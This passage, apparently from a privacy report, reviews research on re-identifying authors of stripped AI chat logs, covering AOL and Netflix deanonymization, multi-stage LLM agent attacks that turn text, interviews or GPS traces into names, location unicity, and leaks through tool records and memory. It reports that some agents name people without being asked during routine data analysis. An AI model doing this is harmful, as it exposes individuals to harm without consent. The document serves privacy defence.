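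The simulated users also revealed different things from real counselling clients. Their level of depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations, but in 27% of the real counselling transcripts used for comparison. A person's sex came up in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. Wang and colleagues accept that they probably overestimate how much people reveal about their mental health and underestimate how much they reveal about other attributes.

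The test also does not isolate inference or the effect of stripping identifiers. The researchers removed nothing from the conversations, and they counted an attribute as exposed whether the user had stated it or only hinted at it. That distinction hardly matters here to someone holding a stripped log, because a diagnosis is not a direct identifier and stays in the log even when the user states it outright.

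### Whether users can see it coming

If people could tell what their messages reveal, they could decide for themselves what to leave out. Two of the same researchers had already tested how well people can tell in *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025). The study showed 240 Americans short artificial comments and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. Only one attribute could be inferred from each comment, but the participants didn't know that.

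Participants spotted the right attribute 48% of the time. The researchers put chance at 40%, because two of the five answers ("likely" and "very likely") counted as spotting it. The rate ranged from 67% for location to 21% for occupation. In one comment, the writer says that passengers showed more respect after a thirtieth birthday, which was enough for a model to infer that the writer was a taxi driver. Only 8% of participants spotted the attribute in all four of their comments, and daily chatbot users did no better than others.

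They did have some sense of the risk, but too little to rely on. Their combined scores imply that they correctly ruled out about 68% of the attributes that the model couldn't infer. Even when the researchers revealed the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it, only 28% of the rewrites worked.

These were strangers' comments, and people may judge their own messages better because they know the truth about themselves. That knowledge could also make it harder to see what their messages reveal. The pharmacist knows why she needs Tuesday mornings off, so she notices that she left out the reason, but she may not notice that "aseptic unit" reveals her job.

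### Whether an inference is a breach

Some privacy researchers would object to calling such guesses a leak. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) defended the US Census Bureau's plan to protect its figures with differential privacy. Critics had shown that the protected figures still helped them predict voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses.

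The specialists replied with an example about smoking. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher, but the studies didn't violate his privacy, since he may not even have been born when researchers carried them out. To conclude otherwise, they wrote, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the related point that tests comparing a reader's beliefs before and after a release count everything the reader learns as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

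This is a good argument about statistics, but it doesn't apply to a chat log. The conclusion about Mr S needs both a general pattern, which came from the studies, and the fact that he smokes, which somebody had to reveal. When a model reads a chat log, the pattern comes from its training and the personal facts come from the log. Without the pharmacist's log, a reader would still know that people who handle chemotherapy orders often work in hospital pharmacies, but could conclude nothing about her. Her own data makes the inference possible, so it meets Garfinkel and colleagues' condition for a breach.

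The smoking argument therefore supports an operator that publishes general findings from a million logs and limits how much any one person's log can affect them, but not one that hands over the logs themselves.

Jayaraman and Evans draw a distinction that is more useful for logs by asking how much an attack achieves beyond imputation, which means filling in a missing value from general patterns. In one test, the attacker tried to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from Texas hospital records. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation was right for 62 of the 100, and full access to a model trained on the patients' own data raised that only to 64. With 50 records to learn from, imputation was right for 24 and the attack with the model for 50.

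So most of what an attacker could learn from the model was about the population, and it helped only an attacker who didn't already know it. Jayaraman and Evans agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that a population pattern poses a privacy risk when it makes guesses about an individual more accurate, even if that person's record was never in the data. But they separate this from the risk a person could avoid by keeping her record out.

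Applied to a log, their approach measures what the log adds to what a particular reader already knows. A colleague who already knows the pharmacist's grade may still learn about her Tuesday mornings. An advertiser who knows only that she uses the assistant also learns from the pension question. The test therefore needs a separate baseline for each reader.

Sharing logs seems hard to defend on the grounds that the operator passes on only what the pharmacist chose to write and that readers are free to draw their own conclusions. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a principle of this kind, under which someone who gives up her right to privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever others infer from it. Even if that principle is sound, it seems a poor fit for chat logs, because the pharmacist gave the information to an assistant to get an email written, not to every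 later reader. And if people spot the inferable attribute only 48% of the time, it is hard to say they knowingly gave it up.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt focus on how inferences affect people rather than on where the knowledge came from. They point to outside companies that have used Facebook data to decide who is eligible for a loan. European data protection law, they argue, gives people some control over the data companies collect about them, but very little over the conclusions companies draw. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them.

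They propose a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is accurate. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. The right would apply whether the pattern came from the person's own data or other people's, and whether the guess was right or wrong. The women whom Llama misidentified as men would therefore have grounds to complain under this proposal, but not under the smoking argument.

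For a stripped log, this would shift attention from what the text contains to what its holder does with it. A company that used the pharmacist's log to estimate her income and set a price would have to justify the estimate, even if it never learned her name. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore recommend that the law not focus only on whether people are identifiable. Under their remedy, though, the pharmacist could challenge an inference only if she knew about it, and a company that holds her log without her name or address has no obvious way to tell her.

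## Testing whether the author can be named

A company that holds the pharmacist's log without her name could still try to identify her. Testing question B means making that attempt and counting how often the attacker names the right person, names the wrong person or declines to guess. An attacker who guesses only when the evidence is strong usually gets more of the guesses right (higher precision) but identifies fewer authors (lower recall), so the two measures are much more informative together.

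### AOL's search logs

In the summer of 2006, a team at the internet company AOL put about 20 million web searches by 657,000 users online, hoping to help academic researchers, after replacing each user name with a number. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, showed that a user could still be identified from the searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for houses sold in one subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The two reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

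AOL separated the searches from the accounts, much as Google does with the chats it passes to reviewers, but left the text as users had typed it. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the queries contained Social Security numbers. A redaction tool would probably have removed the surname, so the reporters would have had to search a neighbourhood instead of a family. The case is therefore good evidence that separating logs from accounts is not enough to protect users, but weaker evidence about logs with the names removed.

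Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the AOL logs in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They used a language model to discard histories in which users identified themselves, for example by searching for their own name. They then chose 40 long histories from the rest, in which users repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. They gave these to an agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. The researchers accepted a name only if they could corroborate it from public sources, which they did for 10 of the 40 users. Some of the 10 had searched for a business listed in a public register, and others for an unusual project or competition that was also mentioned elsewhere.

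The 40 histories were chosen because they were rich in clues, so the rate of ten out of 40 can't be extended to all 657,000 users. Also, no one asked the ten people whether the searches were theirs, as the reporters had done with Arnold.

### Netflix ratings and a rule for abstaining

In October 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each record held only films, ratings and dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how many films an attacker would need to know about to find a particular subscriber's record. Their method has three steps:

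1. Score every record by how well its ratings and dates agree with what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people rated.
2. Compare the best score with the second best.
3. If the best is far enough ahead, return that record. Otherwise, report that there is no match.

In simplified form, the score of a record r is

score(r) = Σ w(i) × sim(i, r), with w(i) = 1 / log n(i)

Here sim(i, r) measures how closely the record agrees with the attacker's information on film i, and n(i) is the number of subscribers who rated that film. With natural logarithms, a film that 50 people rated has a weight of 0.26 and one that 100,000 people rated has a weight of 0.09, so one obscure film counts for about as much as three popular ones. In the pharmacist's log, the aseptic unit would likewise get more weight than the party food because fewer people would mention it.

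Under the abstention rule, the method reports a match only if the gap between the two best scores exceeds 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. The rule matters because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, and if the target's record is missing, some other record will still score highest. Barth-Jones raised the same problem with the Weld match, since the real patient might not have been on the voter list. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested their rule by running the attack on a target, deleting the target's record and running it again. With enough information about the target, the method usually found the record before the deletion and reported no match afterward.

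Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%.

To try this on real people, the researchers took the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. They found two matches. The best record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next in one match and 15 in the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are hard to explain by luck. This result can't be used to estimate the share of IMDb users who could be found, because most of them may not have been in the Netflix data.

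Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, later described the general principle in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth. Knowing that someone lives in Calderwick provides about 17 bits, and knowing that they are a pharmacist provides about 10. That leaves about 6 bits, which corresponds to the 58 or so pharmacists counted earlier. Adding bits, like multiplying rates, assumes that the details are independent. Hundreds of small facts can supply the remaining bits without a birth date or postcode.

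Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that had only a plain-language instruction to compare films, ratings and dates. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave each agent a few of a target's ratings, with errors added. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method each found 97 to 99% of the targets. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79%, the 2008 method 56 to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%, with large differences between pools.

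Part of GPT-5's lead may come from the design of the test. Every target was in the pool, so the older method's rule for abstaining could only reduce its number of correct answers. The pools were also 480 times smaller than Netflix's dataset. The reduction in labour is probably more important, since nobody had to design a scoring formula for the agents.

### Four stages for free text

Film ratings arrive in columns, and chat messages don't. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, adapted the Netflix attack to text by giving language models the parts that columns used to make easy. Their method has four stages:

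1. **Extract.** A model reads everything a person wrote and summarises the identifying facts. For the pharmacist, these might be the hospital pharmacy, Calderwick, the pay band and five-year-old twins.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks out the closest candidates from a large collection of profiles.
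3. **Reason.** A more capable model compares the shortlisted candidates with the summary and chooses one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold. This does the job of Netflix's rule about the gap between scores.

The extract stage is the attribute inference of the previous section, used here to produce search terms.

The researchers tested the method on people whose accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to its owner's account among about 89,000. This simulates someone who knows a person's name and wants to find what that person has written anonymously.

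| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search, reason and calibrate | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The share of people found at 99% precision rose from 0.1% to nearly half. The paper's analysis of pool size gives 33% for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are far above 0.1%. The baseline is low partly because the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers, to use the Netflix method. The comparison shows that column matching works badly on text, but not how well a patient human investigator would have done.

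Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. A line fitted to the results for all pool sizes, from 10 to 89,000, drops about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates. Recall also depended on how much people had written. In a separate test on Reddit users who discuss films, the method found 3% of those who mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

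A reader of a stripped log has the text but not the author's name. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the name in a similar situation by giving it summaries of 338 Hacker News users and letting it search the open web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, for a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

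These users had all linked to their real names on their profiles, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they wrote. Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably inflates recall. The summaries could also keep the names of colleagues, which an operator stripping a log would remove. When the researchers tested the agent on 36 people who had posted on Reddit for advice on software careers, it named only 9 correctly. Once the direct identifiers were removed, many of these users' posts contained mostly generic technical discussion.

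### Interviews and chats with AI

People write forum posts for a public audience. The best-studied records of people talking to an AI are 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. Its chatbot Claude asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic redacted some details before publication.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had her first positive results within a day of the release. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), she used one model to pick out the scientists who mentioned published work and another to search the web for the publications they described. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Ko and colleagues also tested ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the results with their denominators.

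| Test | What the attacker worked on | Matches | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews that mention published work, out of 125 with scientists | 6 | By hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews that discuss past research, from the same 125 | 9 | By hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientist interviews | 6 | By hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 | Agreement between repeated runs |
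| Ko and colleagues | 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people | 1 | Membership of the group |

Li matched six interviews to publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author. A paper with five authors only narrows the choice to five people, unless the interview also reveals who did what. Li rejected a seventh match because the project seemed to be still under review, although the search had found earlier papers by many of the same authors. Once that paper is published, someone may be able to name the interviewee from the transcript already released.

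The agent used by Lermen and colleagues named 11 scientists, but the researchers rejected two of them because the transcripts contradicted those scientists' academic profiles. Ko and colleagues can't tell whether the six people they identified are the same ones Li identified, since neither team revealed any names.

Wen and Li's 43 matches, 3.4% of all the interviews, rest on weaker evidence. Their first pass produced confident answers for 124 interviews, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to organisations. They reran the promising cases and generally counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This removes flukes, but a wrong match would still pass if the model misread a clue the same way every time. Wen and Li say the matches remain uncertain.

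Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the publication of their transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a reasonable defence of the release if people understood what they were agreeing to. It also means the results don't measure how well Anthropic's most careful privacy protections work. According to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson said the company follows rigorous protocols where research participants expect anonymity.

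The interviewed scientists are also unusually easy to find by searching, because the interviewer asked each one to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. Most people don't begin a chat with that much detail, though an assistant's follow-up questions can draw it out. Li told Northeastern University that people share a lot about themselves gradually and may not realise how much it adds up to.

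The ChatGPT conversations most closely resemble the pharmacist's log. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 sessions from their own group, had a model choose 30 that raised privacy concerns, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. They gave all 30 together to an agent, which combined an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of career events to name one member of the group.

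One in 30 is hard to interpret because the researchers had no record of who wrote which conversation. The 30 conversations could have come from 12 people or from three. The researchers could check that the person named belonged to the research group, but not directly that this person had written those messages. An agent that correctly identified the group might have found its members on a web page and picked one. The result is good evidence that a stranger can use masked chats to find the right small group, and somewhat weaker evidence that the agent found the right person.

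### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to remove the doubt about who is who. It is a set of 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person whose name the testers know. They made it as follows:

1. They found people who had given their names on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves.
2. A language model listed each person's attributes from those pages.
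3. Another model wrote an interview about using AI at work, with the same eight core questions for everyone and answers based on the person's attributes.
4. Two models flagged contradictions and exposed identifiers, people reviewed the flagged interviews, and the researchers removed all personal names.

Wen and Li then told various models to identify each interviewee, with up to ten web searches and no results from r/IAmA. A model could propose several names, and its answer counted as correct if the right name was among them. The five best configurations, each a model with particular settings, scored between 47.0% and 48.3%.

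An attacker could use the models' own confidence ratings to decide which names to believe. For six strong configurations, only 18 to 45% of all proposed names were right, but 89 to 97% of those given high or very high confidence were right. The confident names from Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, covered about 39% of the interviews.

Kimi K3 and two other downloadable models also identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching the web, presumably because these people appeared in their training data. Sweeney had to buy a list of names to match against the hospital records, but a large model already contains part of such a list, at least for people with some public profile, and blocking its web access doesn't remove it.

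When the models could search, their main obstacle was finding the right page. Once the interviewee's name appeared in the search results, the models gave the right answer 91% of the time, but the most successful configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. The configurations also identified far more professors than actors, an average of 51% compared with 6%, counting only names given with confidence. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while a film's credits are shared by a whole cast.

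Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real Anthropic ones. The style is therefore realistic, but the artificial interviews may still contain too many clues, because the model was told to include as many of the person's attributes as it naturally could. Every attribute also came from a public web page, whereas much of what the pharmacist wrote about, such as the beige food and the Tuesday mornings, probably isn't on any web page.

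Attackers are also improving quickly. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people when it could search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. (Wen and Li used this sample to test defences, none of which stopped every attack.)

### Naming someone without being asked

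An agent may also name people when its user only wanted an analysis. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, that had exactly one person in common. They asked each model an ordinary business question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of every 20 pairs, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in zero to five.

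Each table had only ten rows, so this was far easier than searching a whole country's population. But the result still weakens a common safeguard. The licence of LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids users to identify anyone, a ban that assumes researchers identify people only on purpose. A researcher who gives an agent a stripped log and a staff list, with an innocent question about both, could receive a name without meaning to look for one.

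### Why the rates differ so much

Reported success rates range from 3% to 67%, and most of the variation has little to do with the quality of the attack. Some of it comes from how much public information exists about the authors under their own names. Hacker News users with LinkedIn pages and professors with publication lists have public descriptions of themselves that can be matched to the text, while a hospital pharmacist may have only a line on a staff page.

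Li's six matches are 25% of the 24 interviews she searched but about 5% of the 125 interviews with scientists, so selection changes the rate about fivefold. The 25% describes the risk to a scientist who discusses published work, and the 5% is closer to the risk for a scientist picked at random from the set. Both figures are useful because the higher one alone would greatly overstate the typical participant's exposure, and the lower one alone would hide the people at greatest risk.

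The researchers also differ in how sure they can be that a match is correct. Lermen and colleagues knew who their Hacker News users were, and Wen and Li knew who was behind the artificial interviews. For the real interviews, researchers could only judge whether a match looked convincing. Real logs with known authors would let them check. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) begins to provide such logs, with 3,989 conversations between 146 developers and coding agents, grouped mainly by the developers' GitHub accounts.

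### When most authors have no match

The remaining difference is whether the author is among the candidates. In the LinkedIn test, every person sought had an account in the pool. An attacker matching a million logs stripped of identifiers against a list of named profiles can't assume that every author is on the list, and could name the wrong person whenever one isn't.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of logs whose author is on the list. For those logs, the attacker names the right person at rate T and the wrong person at rate M. For the other logs, any name is wrong, and the attacker gives one at rate F. Then

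precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50% and both M and F are 2%. If every author is on the list, precision is 50/52, or 96%. Now suppose the attacker has 10,000 logs and only 100 of the authors are on the list:

- Among the 100, the attacker names 50 correctly and 2 incorrectly.
- Among the other 9,900, the attacker gives 198 names, all wrong.

Only 50 of the 250 names are right, so precision has fallen to 20% even though the attacker's method hasn't changed. With 1,000 authors on the list, it would be 71%. The success rate from a test in which everyone has a match is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a name the attacker gets from a large release.

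The attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold and naming fewer people. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method, at 90% precision, would still find 9% of the people who have a match, even if only one author in 10,000 had a match.

That estimate seems too optimistic about precision. Among a million authors, 100 would have a match, and the attacker would name 9 of them correctly. A precision of 90% then allows only one wrong name among the other 999,900. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the method made no errors on those, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would produce about 600 wrong names. The test shows that the most confident guesses are very good, but it is too small to show that precision would stay at 90% when so few authors have a match.

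A targeted attacker has an easier task. A ward manager who opens a log from the local hospital has only a few dozen colleagues to consider, and the author is probably one of them, so π in the formula is close to 1. Even if a mass search has low precision, the author may still be easy to identify for someone who knows her and sees her log.

### What a name adds to a log

Naming the author links every statement in the log to her, including those that weren't used to find her. Before, the message about Tuesday mornings showed only that some pharmacist needs 12 weeks of absences, but now it shows this about a particular woman with an employer, a landlord and an insurer. The attacker may need only her job, her town and the twins to identify her, and then gets the pension question and everything else in the 200 messages.

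In the Netflix attack, the attacker uses ratings that someone chose to publish on IMDb to find all the ratings in that person's Netflix record. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred one man's apparent political views from his ratings of two documentaries, and guessed at his religious views from his ratings of two films about the life of Jesus. In the Anthropic interviews, some scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described using AI in ways that might break their institution's rules. Li points out that linking such remarks to a name could damage a career or a working relationship.

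A name also lets the reader look up information outside the log. A reader who knows who the pharmacist is has less need to estimate her age or income from her messages, because he may be able to find them, or correct a wrong guess, using public records and social media.

If the pharmacist later opens an anonymous account and mentions some of the same details, anyone with the named log can also recognise her there. Lermen and colleagues tested something similar by splitting Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart. Their method correctly matched 38% of 5,000 earlier histories to later ones in a pool of 10,000, at 99% precision.

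But a reader who names the author correctly can still infer false facts about them. Thelma Arnold had searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and a reader who knew only her name and searches might have concluded that she was seriously ill. She told Barbaro and Zeller that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. A reader would make the same mistake with the pharmacist's letter about the bus if she wrote it for a neighbour.

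If a reader names the wrong person, everything in the log is attributed to someone who didn't write it. In the Hacker News test, that would have happened to as many as 25 people. If the reader of the pharmacist's log wrongly identifies a colleague who also has young twins as the author, she may have to explain where she was on Tuesday mornings for 12 weeks, even though she was at work.

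## Timestamps, tool records, voice and images

Software that removes every name from the pharmacist's typed messages leaves the rest of her log unchanged, which includes the time of each request, her device and location, the assistant's calls to other programs, its notes about her, and anything she said aloud or photographed. Each part has its own direct identifiers and needs its own test.

| Part of the log | Direct identifiers | What stays without them | How to test it |
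|---|---|---|---|
| Times, device, location | Device identifier, IP address, home coordinates | Hours of use, phone model, time zone, town | Count the users who share a few known times or places |
| Tool records | Account names, email addresses, folder names that include the user's | Search terms, page addresses, file contents | Have a model guess attributes from these records alone |
| Memory summaries | The user's name | Job, family, health, worries | Count the people who fit, then score guesses |
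| Voice | The voiceprint, names spoken aloud | Words, accent, apparent age, emotion | Match recordings to known speakers, then score guesses |
| Images | Faces, name badges, addresses on letters | Rooms, streets, clothing, other people | Ask a model where the picture was taken and who might be in it |

### Times of use

At 06:12 on 3 February, the pharmacist asked the assistant for an email to the ward managers. If she sent it a few minutes later, every manager's inbox shows the time it arrived. A manager could use that time to look for her in released logs, even if the operator had deleted all the text.

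Suppose the release covers 5,000 people who each sent 200 messages, spread evenly over eight months. Eight months is about 350,000 minutes, so the chance that a given person wrote something in a particular five-minute window is about 0.3%. About 14 other people would match one known email. With two known emails, the expected number of others falls to 0.04, and the log is about 96% likely to be the only match. If the operator kept only the dates, the manager would need to know about 20 of them to be equally sure. Real messages cluster at certain hours, so a message sent at lunchtime is harder to trace to its author than one sent at 06:12.

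The timing of her messages also reveals her routine. A run of messages before 06:30 suggests that she works early shifts. If her phone connects from another town every Tuesday at 09:40, a reader can infer that she got her Tuesday mornings off and roughly where she spends them.

### Four places and times

The best measurements of this kind of exposure come from mobile phone records. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of location data on 1.5 million people, with positions recorded by hour and by phone company antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of them.

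The study measured **unicity**. A tester picks a person, draws a few points at random from that person's record, and counts how many records in the dataset contain all of them. Unicity is the share of people for whom that count is one.

This is Sweeney's count applied to places and times, which suit it better than any other part of a log because hours and antennas have a standard form. Software can count exact matches instead of estimating them from national rates. An operator can also widen the hours and areas in steps, as k-anonymity requires. But every hour of a location record acts as another column, so grouping similar records has the problem that Aggarwal described for wide tables.

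Making location data coarser gives only limited protection. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of unique people falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. If that relationship held exactly, the data would have to be about 1,000 times coarser to halve that share. *There goes Wally* (2018) found that someone with a full location record had a better than 90% chance of being unique even when positions were accurate only to 5 km.

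The publishers of *YJMob100K*, a dataset of 100,000 phone users in a Japanese city, rounded positions to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours, and hid the city and the dates. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports an attack that recovered the real dates. Knowing one point was then enough to single out about 13% of users, and knowing two was enough for about 97%.

Critics have argued that these figures are high only because the datasets are small. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) checked his method on a million people.

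El Emam's method assumes that anyone who isn't unique has exactly one double. In a sample of 200,000 from that million, a person's double would be missing 80% of the time, so most people with doubles would look unique. With two known points, 86% of the sample looked unique. If *a* is the share who are unique in the full million, then

a + 0.8 × (1 − a) = 0.86

and *a* is 30%. The real figure was about 70%. The method fails because many people who aren't unique have several doubles, so they seldom look unique in the sample, and more of those who do look unique really are.

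Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Their lower bound is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The result varies between places. In phone records from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers and that further points raised this only to about 80%.

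A person whose record is unique in one dataset can still be hard to find in another. In *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017) compared phone records with transport smart card records, each covering several million people. With one week of data, they expected to match 16.8% of people who made three or four trips a day. With four weeks, they expected to match over 55%. Matching takes time because two companies rarely record the same person at the same moment.

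The 95% figure doesn't apply directly to chat logs. A log records a position only when the user opens the assistant, and the pharmacist's IP address would usually give the operator only a rough location, the town of Calderwick. Once a reader knows the town, another 199 records of it add nothing, and most of the remaining identifying information is in the timestamps. The figure is a better guide if she lets the app use GPS and carries her phone everywhere.

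### From coordinates to a name

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether an agent could turn GPS points into a name. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around their real homes and workplaces, adding invented leisure stops. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in five main steps:

1. Find the spot where the phone spends its nights, to within about 11 metres, and the spot where it spends working days.
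2. Turn both into addresses, and list possible employers near the workplace.
3. Check the national building register to see how many households live at the home address. If it is a large block, the search may stop here.
4. Search public directories for residents, and compare them with the possible employers.
5. Look for independent confirmation, and give a name only if the evidence holds up.

The agent gave 19 names, and 18 were right. It thus identified 42% of the volunteers, and 72% of the 25 whom the researchers had judged identifiable after searching the web themselves. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. For comparison, the researchers cite a 2007 study in which Krumm used GPS records and an online phone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers.

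In two of the cases it missed, the agent had found the right person but decided the evidence was too weak. A less cautious attacker would have named more people and made more mistakes.

The success rate depends heavily on housing and public records. About half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, and 19 were listed in a public residential register. Real phone data would be noisier than the simulation, although leisure stops, such as a weekly choir practice, could provide extra clues. The study shows that the attack requires few resources and works on some people, but 43 volunteers are too few to estimate its success rate across a whole country.

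A town-level location would not get the agent past step 1. But if the pharmacist's log includes GPS positions, the messages she sends late in the evening will cluster at her house, so the coordinates will reveal her address even if the operator deletes it from the text.

### Tool records and coding sessions

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) asked developers to upload chats with coding agents and told them that an upload would include every command the agent ran, its output, and the contents of every file the agent read or wrote. If the pharmacist asked an agent to tidy the staff rota, her log would contain her colleagues' names and shifts, even though she had typed none of them.

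Identifiers also turn up in places that a filter built for prose may miss. A file path often contains the computer owner's name. According to *AgentTell* (2026), one widely used browser agent saves the address of every page it visits, the result of each action and its own notes, and a page address can contain a user name or an order number. Before releasing its agent data, *CatchBench* (2026) scanned it for seven patterns, including email addresses and home-folder paths, and found no matches. The paper adds that this does not guarantee "that no indirect identifier survives".

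Data publishers have handled such records differently. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran Presidio over every user and assistant turn, then used a second tool to remove passwords and access keys. An operator copying this method would also need to run it on command output and file contents. TraceLab, a dataset described in *AgentLogs* (2026), removes prompts, tool inputs and agent output altogether.

Coding logs have an additional weakness because the finished work is often public. *AgentLogs* contains 635,886 sessions in which agents worked on popular GitHub projects, typically until they opened or updated a proposed change to the code. A project's public history usually shows who made or approved each change and when. Anyone with a stripped log of such a session can search for a distinctive line of code and may find a name beside it. Some developers have also published the chats themselves, and *How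 Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 exported sessions from public GitHub projects.

Tool records can reveal things about a user even without the conversation. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people, each with 17 known attributes, and had agents use real tools to carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them. Four language models then tried to guess the attributes from the tool records alone.

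On average, the models got 26% of attributes right, or about 4.5 per person, compared with 18%, or about 3, when they guessed without any records. When the researchers linked all four tasks by the same person, accuracy rose to 33%. Most of the useful information came from the instructions the agent sent and the results it got back. Including the instructions raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over a record that showed only which tools the agent had used and in what order.

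The models recovered exact identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, but the researchers had kept personal identifiers out of the tasks they generated. Real users book flights and order prescriptions in their own names, so their tool records would contain many more identifiers before any were removed. For records with identifiers removed, the modest gain in guessing attributes is the more relevant result.

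### Memory summaries

An assistant's memory of a user is the part of a log where personal information is most concentrated. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the histories of 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request, judging by a search for words such as "remember" and "store".

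About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% described the user's state of mind. One entry gives the user's name and says they fear failure, especially in big career decisions. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts such as health information unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

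A memory of the pharmacist would resemble the summary that the attack by Lermen and colleagues produces in its first stage, so someone who receives the memory can skip that stage. The operator can also use the memory as a quick first test, without reading the log's 200 messages. If the memory alone fits only one or two people, the full log is at least as identifying.

### Copies that trackers already hold

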